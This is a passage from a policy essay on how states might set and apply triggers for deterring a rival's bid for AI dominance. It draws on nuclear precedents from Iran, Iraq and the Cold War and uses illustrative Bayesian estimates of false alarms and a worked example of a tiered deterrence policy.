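Nobody can say how Beijing or Washington would apply wording like this, because there is no well-known case of a state attacking a rival's AI project to enforce a trigger. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear cases, where governments have often had to decide when another country's activities justified a response. Investigators or historians could sometimes check later what those governments had believed. The American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM, has become much deadlier since they wrote in September 2025.

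### Netanyahu's line on enriched uranium

A nuclear bomb typically needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Centrifuges raise this share in stages, and the early stages take most of the effort. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013) estimates that a country with 20% enriched uranium has done roughly 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

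In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line'* reports that he wanted Iran stopped before it completed medium enrichment, which he expected by the following summer at the latest. In practice, the red line was about one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20%, which the Belfer Center put at 250 kg and BICOM, a British organisation that publishes research on Israel, put at 225 kg.

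Netanyahu drew his line at enrichment partly because outsiders could see it. In an account of his speech quoted by Common Dreams (2012), he compared enriched uranium to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse, and noted that the uranium plants were visible. A line at warhead assembly would have been closer to the harm, but Israel might not have known when Iran crossed it. JCPA, an Israeli policy institute, cites the former American defence secretary Robert Gates, who asked how anyone could tell that Iran had not assembled a weapon if it went to the threshold.

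The result was an activity trigger with a numerical threshold, which served as a proxy for capability because a country with that much uranium could make a bomb within months. It was also easy to monitor, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, regularly reported how much uranium Iran had. In August 2012 Iran held just over 90 kg enriched to 20%, after turning some of its stock into fuel for a research reactor. In late 2013 it held nearly 200 kg as gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further, and agreed with the United States and other powers to dilute all of it or convert it to oxide within six months. Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake", though the Belfer Center argued that he should have welcomed it by his own measure.

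Iran stayed below the line, as a deterred state would, but it also worked around it. It kept enriching uranium to 20% until the deal, and it kept installing centrifuges, which the line did not count and which would let it reach weapons grade faster if it chose to. Netanyahu's threat may not explain the restraint, because Iran had started converting its uranium into oxide for reactor fuel before the speech, and it could turn the oxide back into gas. The episode is therefore good evidence that outsiders can monitor a limit on a physical quantity, but weaker evidence that the limit changed Iran's plans.

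Setting a numerical red line did not prevent arguments about whether Iran had crossed it. The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line* reports that Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, said Iran had crossed the line, while Netanyahu said it had not. The cartoon Netanyahu used to show the line did not specify, for example, whether uranium still counted after Iran had converted it.

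### How the line went out of date

A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran abandoned its commitments in steps between 2019 and 2021. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. The table gives Iran's uranium stocks in the months before Israel attacked in June 2025, using figures from the IAEA's reports in May (IAEA, 2025) and September (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

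| Uranium held as gas | 8 February 2025 | 17 May 2025 | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched up to 20% | 606.8 kg | 274.5 kg | 184.1 kg |
| Enriched up to 60% | 274.8 kg | 408.6 kg | 440.9 kg |

An analyst who tracked only uranium enriched to 20% would have seen Iran's stockpile fall by more than two-thirds in four months. Iran was feeding this uranium into centrifuges to make 60% material, which is closer to what a bomb needs. A trigger based on the stockpile should therefore cover uranium "enriched to 20% or more". A compute limit could fail in the same way if it counted only new training runs and ignored further training of the rival's existing models.

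The IAEA knew much more about Iran's uranium than any government knows about a rival's unreleased AI models, but its knowledge had gaps. It verified the 60% uranium when operators detached the cylinders from the process, and relied on Iranian estimates for only a small part of the total stock. It did not know how many centrifuges Iran had made for enriching more uranium, because Iran had removed the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022.

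### Stock and decision in June 2025

In March 2025 Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2025). She also said that Iran's enriched uranium stock was at its highest level and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Her office added in its written assessment (ODNI, 2025) that pressure on Khamenei to restart the programme had probably grown, and that the final decision was his.

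Both of Gabbard's statements could be true. A government that had set its intent trigger at a decision to build a bomb would have waited, while one with a trigger based on the uranium stockpile would have acted.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in later, and the strikes lasted until 24 June. Netanyahu (2025), announcing the attack in *Operation Rising Lion*, gave reasons of all three kinds. He said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. He also said it had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn the uranium into a weapon, and that its leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades. He did not describe the new steps, so the uranium claim was the only one about the programme that outsiders could readily check.

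In CBS News' *Secretary of State Marco Rubio on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2025), the American secretary of state gave a narrower justification. Brennan asked whether the United States had seen an Iranian order to build a weapon. Rubio called the question irrelevant because Iran already had everything it needed, which is a capability trigger. But he then used the same facts as evidence of intent, asking why Iran would enrich uranium to 60% or bury things 300 feet under a mountain unless it wanted a bomb. Brennan attributed another explanation to American intelligence: Iran wanted to be able to build a bomb and to use that ability as leverage.

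Rubio argued that the United States could not wait for an order to build a nuclear weapon, because Iran would not announce it and would have all the pieces in place by the time anyone found out. Abecassis makes much the same objection to waiting until a rival has automated its AI research. The argument for an early trigger is reasonable, but Iran may not have known that the trigger was capability rather than an order. Gabbard had said in public that American agencies were watching for a decision by Khamenei. An Iranian official could have concluded that the United States would tolerate a large stock of enriched uranium as long as Khamenei had not decided to build a weapon.

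According to Rubio, the actual warning was a letter in which President Trump gave Khamenei 60 days to make progress on a deal. Failing to reach an agreement by a deadline is a different condition from having uranium or deciding to build a bomb. A state that intends to attack unless it gets a deal should say so in its red line, so that its rival doesn't have to work it out from intelligence testimony.

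### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended most inspections. As a result, Israel and the United States enforced one trigger but lost much of the information they would need to monitor the next one. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the attack began. It withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

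On 28 February 2026 they attacked again. Trump referred to "imminent threats" from Iran in his address (Fortune, 2026). The White House (2026) told Congress that Iran was still seeking the means to possess and use nuclear weapons. In April, Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its programme at a different location, making clear that it had no intention of giving up (White House, *President Trump Delivers Powerful Primetime Address on Operation Epic Fury*, 2026).

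In Rediff's *Iran's nuke programme would've gone 'immune within months'* (2026), Netanyahu emphasises hardening, saying that Iran was building underground bunkers that would soon have put its missile and nuclear programmes beyond attack. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, reported that his office gave the same reason and said it had also expected a large Iranian attack.

In this case, a government cited hardening as a reason for war. According to the Israeli government, Iran began building the bunkers after the strikes of June 2025, so those strikes helped create a justification for the second attack.

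American intelligence did not support all of these claims. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) quotes written testimony from March in which Gabbard said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June strikes. If the trigger was renewed enrichment, the alarm was false by her account. But her testimony doesn't rule out Netanyahu's claim, because a country can dig bunkers long before it installs centrifuges in them.

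Nuclear triggers also can't fully explain the campaign against Iran. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* contrasts the limited American strikes of 2025 with those of February 2026, which also targeted Iran's leaders, military installations and missile factories. The 2026 strikes killed Khamenei, whom American analysts had studied for years to judge whether he would order a bomb. Much of what they had learned may not apply to his successors.

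In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency also did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material. Iran refused to discuss restarting inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as a pretext for strikes, which have twice followed IAEA findings.

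Iran has an interest in blaming its attackers for its own secrecy, but a government that opens its data centres to inspectors might still worry that the findings will be used to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. The strikes on Iran may have delayed its nuclear programme in this way, but without inspections nobody outside the country can tell how long the delay will last.

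### Iraq's ambitions and its missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons. Investigators could check its claims on the ground because a US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and occupied the country. The Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons, and its head, Charles Duelfer, published its findings in autumn 2004.

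| | The estimate of October 2002 | Duelfer's findings in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but no nuclear ones | No stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions |
| Programmes | Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and most agencies thought it was rebuilding the nuclear one | Iraq ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
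| Intentions | Saddam Hussein was still intent on acquiring nuclear weapons | Saddam wanted to restore his weapons capability after sanctions ended, but had no formal written plan |

The agencies came closest to the truth on Saddam's intentions but badly misjudged his capabilities. A trigger based on intent alone would have fired against a government with no stockpile and no active nuclear weapons programme. A capability trigger would not have fired if the agencies had assessed Iraq's capability correctly, but they believed Iraq had crossed the threshold.

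Analysts' assumptions about Iraq probably contributed to the error. Most agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. A Senate inquiry in 2004 concluded that analysts had presumed Iraq had active programmes and therefore treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

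Saddam also had a reason to leave doubt about his weapons. Duelfer concluded that Saddam had to show he had disarmed to get sanctions lifted, which he wanted, but also wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. An AI power could face the same conflict if it wanted to reassure one rival while frightening another. Its boasts would then be poor evidence of its capability, and its refusal to admit inspectors would be poor evidence of a bid for dominance.

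Duelfer could question captured officials and search Iraqi files, but found no written plan to revive the weapons programs. He based his conclusion about Saddam's intentions largely on what Saddam and his lieutenants said and how they had behaved. A foreign government judging the purpose of an AI project would usually have less evidence.

### Operation RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 the Soviet Union started RYaN, an intelligence operation to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The name came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders would have only minutes to respond once missiles were in the air, so they wanted earlier signs. They reasoned that a government planning such an attack would first have to make many preparations, such as moving its leaders to safety and collecting blood for casualties. Soviet officers abroad could watch for these activities.

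Some of the instructions are public because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, was secretly working for British intelligence. In 1983 Moscow told its London officers to monitor lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to watch blood donation centres for unusual activity. All of these signs have ordinary explanations, such as officials working late on a budget. Moscow also asked whether the price paid to blood donors was rising, not realising that British donors were unpaid.

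The reporting system made these errors worse. Gordievsky recalled that officers who did not expect an attack still reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then grew more worried and asked for more. The results of a checklist used in this way depend on how hard people are looking as well as on what the rival is doing.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Such an exercise resembles preparation for an attack, and this one took place during a tense period, two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The KGB sent its officers an urgent message that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to a higher state of readiness.

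How dangerous this was remains disputed. In a secret 1990 report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and criticised earlier American estimates for dismissing signs that the Soviet fear was real. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used archives from the former Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to argue that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war. Mark Kramer, another Cold War historian, has also described it as a non-crisis.

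The higher readiness of some Soviet units could have been a precaution or a step towards an attack, so it fits both views. The episode is therefore strong evidence that an activity checklist can produce misleading reports, but much weaker evidence that such reports nearly caused a war. Soviet leaders had other information and did not have to act on the checklist alone.

An intelligence service could easily write a similar list for AI. It might include a laboratory that stops publishing, researchers who cancel foreign travel, and a data centre that suddenly uses more electricity. Anyone using the list should first find out how often these things happen at laboratories with ordinary commercial plans. They should also ask their officers to report evidence that a rival is not making a bid for dominance. Gordievsky's colleagues had little encouragement to report evidence that no attack was coming.

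### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and two competent teams should get nearly the same result. Tests of an AI model's capabilities can give different results depending on the harness and on how the testers score cheating. Counting chips is easier than measuring capabilities, but a limit on uranium stays useful for longer than a limit on compute, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes much less than the amount of compute needed for a given capability.

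Enriched uranium is harder to replace than a model's weights. A state that loses its stock has to enrich more, but an AI laboratory that loses a data centre may have copies of the weights elsewhere. The laboratory would still need chips to run them, so the attack could slow the project. The attacker could not assume, however, that it had destroyed the dangerous model.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few civilian uses, so Iran's stock of it was suspicious in itself. An AI system that can do research is less suspicious because it is valuable to almost any technology company. Iran had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors. AI laboratories have no comparable obligation to foreign governments, and refusing to admit inspectors from a rival country would be normal commercial behaviour.

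Governments ran the nuclear programmes in Iran and Iraq, so American analysts could ask whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb. Private firms lead AI development, at least in the United States, and an American company could automate its research without any order from the president. An intent trigger that depended on the head of government would miss this. The company might also reveal more than a secret government programme would, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they published figures on their use of AI in research.

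Iran and Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike the United States and China. The attacks on Iran are therefore weak evidence of whether the United States or China would attack the other over an AI project. RYaN did involve two nuclear powers, and neither attacked despite the alarming reports.

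## Comparing the three kinds by false alarms and missed warnings

Any AI trigger will produce some false alarms, like the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, and some missed warnings. The table rates how easily each of the three kinds of trigger can be observed, gamed and misread. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Kind | Observability | Resistance to gaming | Resistance to misreading |
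|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Poor: outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps for internal use | Poor: a laboratory can withhold results or skip the hardest tests | Good: few harmless projects yet have a model that can automate AI research |
| Activity | Fair: satellites can find large data centres but cannot see who does the research inside | Fair: a rival can advance in small steps but cannot easily hide a large site | Fair: an ordinary cloud business also buys chips and builds data centres |
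| Intent | Poor: governments can keep their decisions secret | Poor: a rival can call its programme medical research | Poor: politicians and companies boast for many other reasons |

Poor observability and gaming mostly cause missed warnings, while misreading causes false alarms. A capability trigger should therefore raise few false alarms but miss many bids for dominance. An activity trigger should do the opposite, and an intent trigger does badly on both measures.

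### How often an alarm would be right

A government that receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the rival is really making a bid for dominance. The calculation below is only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of its inputs. It assumes that 5% of the projects a government watches are real bids and the rest are harmless. It also assumes these error rates:

- A capability trigger catches 50% of real bids and 5% of harmless projects.
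- An activity trigger catches 80% of real bids and 20% of harmless projects.
- An intent trigger catches 60% of real bids and 40% of harmless projects.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(real bid, given an alarm) = (5% × hit rate) / (5% × hit rate + 95% × false-alarm rate)

For the capability trigger, this is 2.5% divided by 7.25%, or about 34%. The table applies the same rule to 2,000 imaginary projects, of which 100 are real bids. Its last two rows combine the capability and activity triggers.

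| Trigger | Real bids caught, of 100 | Harmless projects caught, of 1,900 | Chance that an alarm is right | Real bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50 | 95 | 34% | 50% |
| Activity | 80 | 380 | 17% | 20% |
| Intent | 60 | 760 | 7% | 40% |
| Capability and activity together | 40 | 19 | 68% | 60% |
| Either capability or activity | 90 | 456 | 16% | 10% |

Even with the capability trigger, about two in three alarms are false, because there are 19 harmless projects for every real bid. An intent alarm is almost uninformative, since it raises the probability of a real bid only from 5% to 7%. Requiring both capability and activity makes an alarm much more reliable but misses most real bids. Accepting either one catches nearly all of them but produces many more false alarms.

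The results depend heavily on the assumption that 5% of watched projects are real bids. If only 1% were, a capability alarm would be right 9% of the time, and if 20% were, it would be right 71% of the time. Governments can't work out the true share from past cases because there are no confirmed ones. Two analysts could therefore agree on all the intelligence and still disagree about an alarm because they started with different estimates of that share.

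The capability trigger's low false-alarm rate may not last either. If companies achieve their aims, many ordinary commercial models will be able to automate research. If a fifth of harmless projects had such a model, only 12% of capability alarms would be correct.

### Why two alarms may be worth little more than one

The figures for combined triggers assume that the two triggers make mistakes independently. A harmless project has a 5% chance of setting off one and a 20% chance of setting off the other, so on that assumption it has a 1% chance of setting off both.

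In practice, the same projects would tend to set off both triggers. A large commercial laboratory is likely to have a very capable model, a huge data centre and many AI agents doing research, for the same business reasons. The two alarms might also come from one spy who is mistaken or lying. If 4% of harmless projects set off both triggers, an alarm from the pair would be right 34% of the time, no better than a capability alarm alone. The pair would also still miss 60% of real bids.

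The capability and activity triggers can also miss the same bids, because a rival that is good at hiding its models is probably also good at hiding what its laboratories do. In the worst case, every bid that escaped the activity trigger would also escape the capability trigger, and accepting either alarm would miss 20% of bids instead of 10%.

### What gaming does to the figures

Suppose governments making real bids learn to keep their best models away from outsiders, so that the capability trigger catches only 20% of those bids. If harmless projects still set off the trigger as often as before, the chance that an alarm indicates a real bid falls from 34% to 17%.

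The deterring government might not notice the evasion. It would receive 115 alarms instead of 145, which could look like good news, and it would still believe that a third of them were right. Announcing a precise line makes such evasion easier. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND points out that an opponent who knows exactly where a red line is can approach it safely, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away.

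### When an alarm justifies a response

A 34% chance of a real bid could be enough to justify a response or far too little, depending on the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of responding to a harmless project, M the cost of letting a real bid go ahead, and p the probability that the bid is real. A state that responds expects to lose (1 − p) × F, and a state that waits expects to lose p × M. Responding is the better choice when

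p > F / (F + M)

If missing a bid is ten times as bad as a false alarm (M = 10F), the bar is 1/11, or about 9%. The state should then respond to a capability alarm or an activity alarm but not to an intent alarm. Five out of six responses to an activity alarm would be attacks on harmless projects, but under this rule responding would still be better than ignoring the alarm.

At M = 19F the bar is 5%, which is also the share of real bids among all the projects the state watches. If M is higher, the state would act before receiving a signal. A trigger could then help only by not raising an alarm, since the lack of an alarm lowers the probability that a project is a real bid. The table shows how large M would have to be for a state to act with and without an alarm.

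| Trigger | State acts on an alarm if M exceeds | State acts despite silence if M exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.9F | 36F |
| Activity | 4.8F | 76F |
| Intent | 13F | 29F |

This matters because people often call the stakes in AI existential. If someone thinks that losing to a rival would be thousands of times worse than a mistaken attack, none of these triggers is useful to them, because under the rule they should attack every project they watch. That policy also wouldn't deter anyone, since a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

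A mistaken attack could also be existential, as Arnold accepts, because it might start a nuclear war. If F and M are equally large, the bar is 50%, and of the five triggers above only capability and activity together would meet it. The bar depends only on the ratio of F to M, so calling one of them existential does very little to determine it.

There is also reason to doubt that M is so large. Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy each other despite advances in AI. A country with well-protected nuclear forces would then remain very hard to conquer or coerce, even for a rival with much better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The choice between these two views could alone move the bar from 50% to almost nothing.

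The rule also favours attacking too much because it assumes that a response always stops a real bid and does no harm when the target is guilty. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Suppose a response does harm F whether or not the target is guilty, and stops a real bid only half the time. The bar at M = 10F then rises to 20%, and an activity alarm no longer justifies a response.

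### How errors change the rival's choice

The rule tells a state when to carry out its threat, but the threat is meant to deter the rival so that the state doesn't have to. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) considers a similar problem from the adversary's side, using "true" and "false" retaliations. In its simple model, an adversary attacks if the chance of retaliation is below B / (B + C), where B is its gain from attacking and C is the cost of retaliation. If B and C are equal, the chance of retaliation must be at least half to deter an attack.

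False alarms make deterrence harder because a rival that holds back may still be attacked. Suppose a state attacks after every alarm. A rival that gives up its bid then lowers its chance of being attacked from 80% to 20% under the activity trigger, from 50% to 5% under the capability trigger, and from 60% to 40% under the intent trigger. The activity trigger gives the rival the strongest reason to hold back because it produces the largest drop, 60 percentage points, even though the capability trigger's alarms are twice as likely to be right.

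Even a perfect trigger may not deter a rival if the penalty is too mild. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in a 2025 commentary that a rival is about as badly off halting its AI programme as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would have less left for research.

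### The spiral of pre-emption

In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes how errors could also spread between two states that are watching each other, in a "preemptive spiral." Suppose one state receives an unconfirmed report that its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for better information, or it can attack because it expects retaliation to be less harmful than permanent domination. The rival can foresee that it might be attacked, which gives it a reason to strike first, and the first state can foresee that too.

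The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the nuclear version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined an armed homeowner meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Extending the rule for acting shows how little fear this takes. Suppose a state puts the chance of a real bid at 5% and M at 10F. It expects to lose 0.5F by waiting and 0.95F by attacking, so it waits. Now suppose it also fears a first strike by the rival, in which it would lose 3F, and that attacking would prevent the strike. If it thinks the chance of that strike is above 15%, attacking becomes the better choice, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival's AI.

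The example depends on the attack preventing the rival's strike, which is doubtful for AI. A country whose data centres are destroyed still has its missiles and military hackers, so it could still hit the attacker's data centres. A state that fears sabotage may do better to hide its project or finish it sooner. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. The spiral might therefore begin with secrecy and haste, which would make both false alarms and missed warnings more common.

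Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI convinces a leader that it might succeed. He worries more about the two sides' fear of each other in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. By the same reasoning, an alarm about an AI project would be more dangerous during a confrontation over Taiwan than in a quiet year. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers in a crisis might have to handle huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

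Better intelligence should reduce these errors, but collecting it can cause new ones. Arnold recalls that botched spying missions sometimes almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War. Spying can also look like preparation for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it as routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands. A laboratory that finds foreign software on its network can't easily tell whether it is meant to read reports or ruin a training run. As with the RYaN checklist, officers who are told to look harder may simply report more alarming signs.

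### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, analyses three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence might lead a state to make a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

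The newsletter Import AI quotes the framework's four variables, which correspond roughly to parts of the rule for acting. The expected shift in power and the perceived inevitability of conflict affect M, and the cost of a preventive strategy affects F. The fourth variable is how effective the strategy would be. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first mover. Import AI therefore concludes that experts who persuade policymakers that AI will be extremely powerful may also make an attack more likely.

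Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on general intelligence than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is mainly concerned with preventing a monopoly. If the finding is right, a country that is behind may be in more danger of attack than the leader, and the leader could treat ordinary efforts to catch up as a trigger.

Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. He also thinks China might not want to attack an American project. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies reach general intelligence first, learn from them through espionage and then use the technology better. In that case, M would be much smaller for China than MAIM assumes.

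Mueller doubts, based on the historical evidence, that wars start by accident, and notes that leaders tend to avoid risks they know to be large. This counts against the more alarming versions of the spiral. But he expects limited attacks to be harder to deter than major wars, because they seem safer, cheaper and easier to conceal. Covert sabotage therefore seems to have a low F, so a state might carry it out on much weaker evidence than it would need for a missile strike. If the rival discovered the sabotage and retaliated, F would be much higher than the state had assumed.

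Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller were more pessimistic about MAIM itself. They saw no obvious threshold for attacking and doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Their warning is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate because it applies to a world in which both states have adopted MAIM. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China so far seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

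### Whether the race or the threat is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come mostly from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, since rational states without cooperative measures would escalate anyway. Under MAIM, those states would hold talks about red lines, agree on steps of escalation and eventually allow inspections, all of which should make mistakes less likely.

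The illustrative figures support the case for inspections. If inspectors could clear most ordinary data centres and cut the activity trigger's false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%, the chance that an alarm was right would rise from 17% to 46%. The trigger would still catch 80% of real bids.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, make another point in MAIM's favour. A race pushes each side to develop AI faster, while mutual deterrence would slow both down. That would give governments more time to check an alarm before they had to act on it.

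Whether the reply succeeds depends on what states would do without MAIM. If Washington and Beijing would sabotage threatening projects anyway, agreed triggers would probably prevent some mistaken attacks. But if an attack is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash think, a declared policy of sabotage could create dangers that the race alone would not. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while improving their intelligence on them.

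## Combining triggers and matching them to responses

Questioning a rival requires much less evidence than attacking it. Requiring two signs before responding makes an alarm more reliable but misses more real bids, so a policy can allow a mild response to one sign and reserve the harshest response for two signs together. Such a policy needs several triggers, each tied to a response of suitable severity, and a way for the rival to show that an alarm was wrong.

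### A drafting procedure

A drafter can work through five steps:

1. Name the outcome to prevent, so that officials applying the policy later can judge whether a given project could lead to it.
2. Choose the earliest sign of that outcome that the deterring state can observe with the means it already has.
3. Add a second sign of another kind, preferably from a separate source.
4. State the response to each sign and to both together, from the mildest to the most severe.
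5. State how the rival can clear itself, how long it has, and what it gets in return.

The first step matters even to supporters of loose red lines such as Hendrycks and Khoja, who reject "AGI" as too vague a threshold. The second sign should be of a different kind from the first because two signs of the same kind often have the same innocent explanation. For example, a cloud business would explain both a large building and its electricity bill, but not a leaked order to hide research.

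Abecassis, in the MIRI paper on MAIM, gives two reasons for starting with mild responses. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the deterring state can find out whether it needs anything harsher. He adds that escalating in steps could help a government prove its determination.

The last step matters because a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. The way out should also avoid humiliating the rival. Delaney suggests that the United States could give in to Chinese pressure while saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. A policy that required a public confession would rule this out.

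### A worked example

Take the invented country whose president announced a race to superintelligence in month 0 and which gained a decisive lead in month 30. Call it B, and call the country trying to deter it A. A wants to prevent B from gaining lasting dominance through AI, and drafts this policy:

| What sets it off | A's response | How B can clear itself |
|---|---|---|
| B's head of government announces a national programme to build the world's most powerful AI | Written questions, with no penalty | Within 30 days, explain the programme and list every AI site above 200 megawatts |
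| A finds a site above 200 megawatts that is not on the list, or B does not answer | A request for an inspection | Admit inspectors within 60 days |
| B has refused inspection, and two independent sources report a model that can complete month-long AI research projects without human researchers | The strongest response A is prepared to make | Halt the project and admit inspectors before the response begins |

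The wording in the first row avoids the term "superintelligence" because a trigger containing it could fire when an American official announced an ordinary use of AI, such as chatbots for schools. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and that the White House said China had agreed to use the term.

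In month 1, B answers A's questions by listing three sites and describing a programme for medicine and industry. A cannot check the description, but it can compare the list with satellite images. In month 12, A finds a fourth site of 400 megawatts and asks to inspect it. The site might have an innocent explanation, such as a cloud company that finished early without telling anyone. If inspectors confirmed this, the matter would end. B refuses the inspection, citing commercial secrecy, and the deadline passes in month 14.

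How much A learns from a refused inspection depends on how often harmless projects refuse too. In the illustrative figures used earlier, an activity trigger catches 80 real bids and 380 harmless projects, so 17% of its alarms are correct. Suppose A requests an inspection after every alarm and 90% of the real bids refuse. If half the harmless projects also refuse, 27% of refusals come from real bids. If only a tenth of them refuse, 65% do. A therefore learns much more from a refusal if it offers inspections that an ordinary company could accept, for example by promising that inspectors won't copy code or customer data.

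Adding evidence of capability would raise these figures to 79% and 95%, if the capability trigger's errors are independent of the other two signs. But in both cases the full sequence would catch only 36 of the 100 real bids.

The sequence also has a timing problem, because the strongest response has to wait for the slowest sign. B's model reaches the capability threshold in month 27. If A again needs four months to detect this and respond, its response comes in month 31, a month too late. Planning the response after B's refusal might save a few weeks, but that still leaves almost no margin.

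A could instead lower the capability threshold once B has refused, from month-long projects to week-long ones. If the length of project that B's models can complete doubles every four months, the trigger would come about eight months earlier, in month 19, and A could respond in month 23. Ordinary models would be more likely to meet the lower threshold, so the case for responding would depend more on B's refusal.

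Another weakness is that nothing happens to B between refusing in month 14 and meeting the capability threshold. A could impose a limited penalty for refusal and lift it as soon as inspectors arrived. This would discourage secrecy and give A an option between doing nothing and using its strongest response.

### Where the draft fails

Even with these two changes, the policy does badly against the seven conditions for deterrence.

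| Condition | Does the draft meet it? |
|---|---|
| B cannot reach the outcome without crossing the line | No. B can announce nothing and spread its work over sites of 190 megawatts |
| A can monitor the line | Partly. A can see large sites and hear speeches, but it needs spies to learn about an unreleased model |
| A can communicate the line | Mostly. A can publish the policy, but may be unable to reveal the evidence that it has been met |
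| A's capability is credible | Doubtful. The strongest response may only delay B |
| A's will is credible | Yes for questions and small penalties, doubtful for the strongest response |
| The cost exceeds B's gain | Doubtful if B expects to dominate everyone else |
| B responds to costs and benefits | Probably, though a company may be making the decisions |

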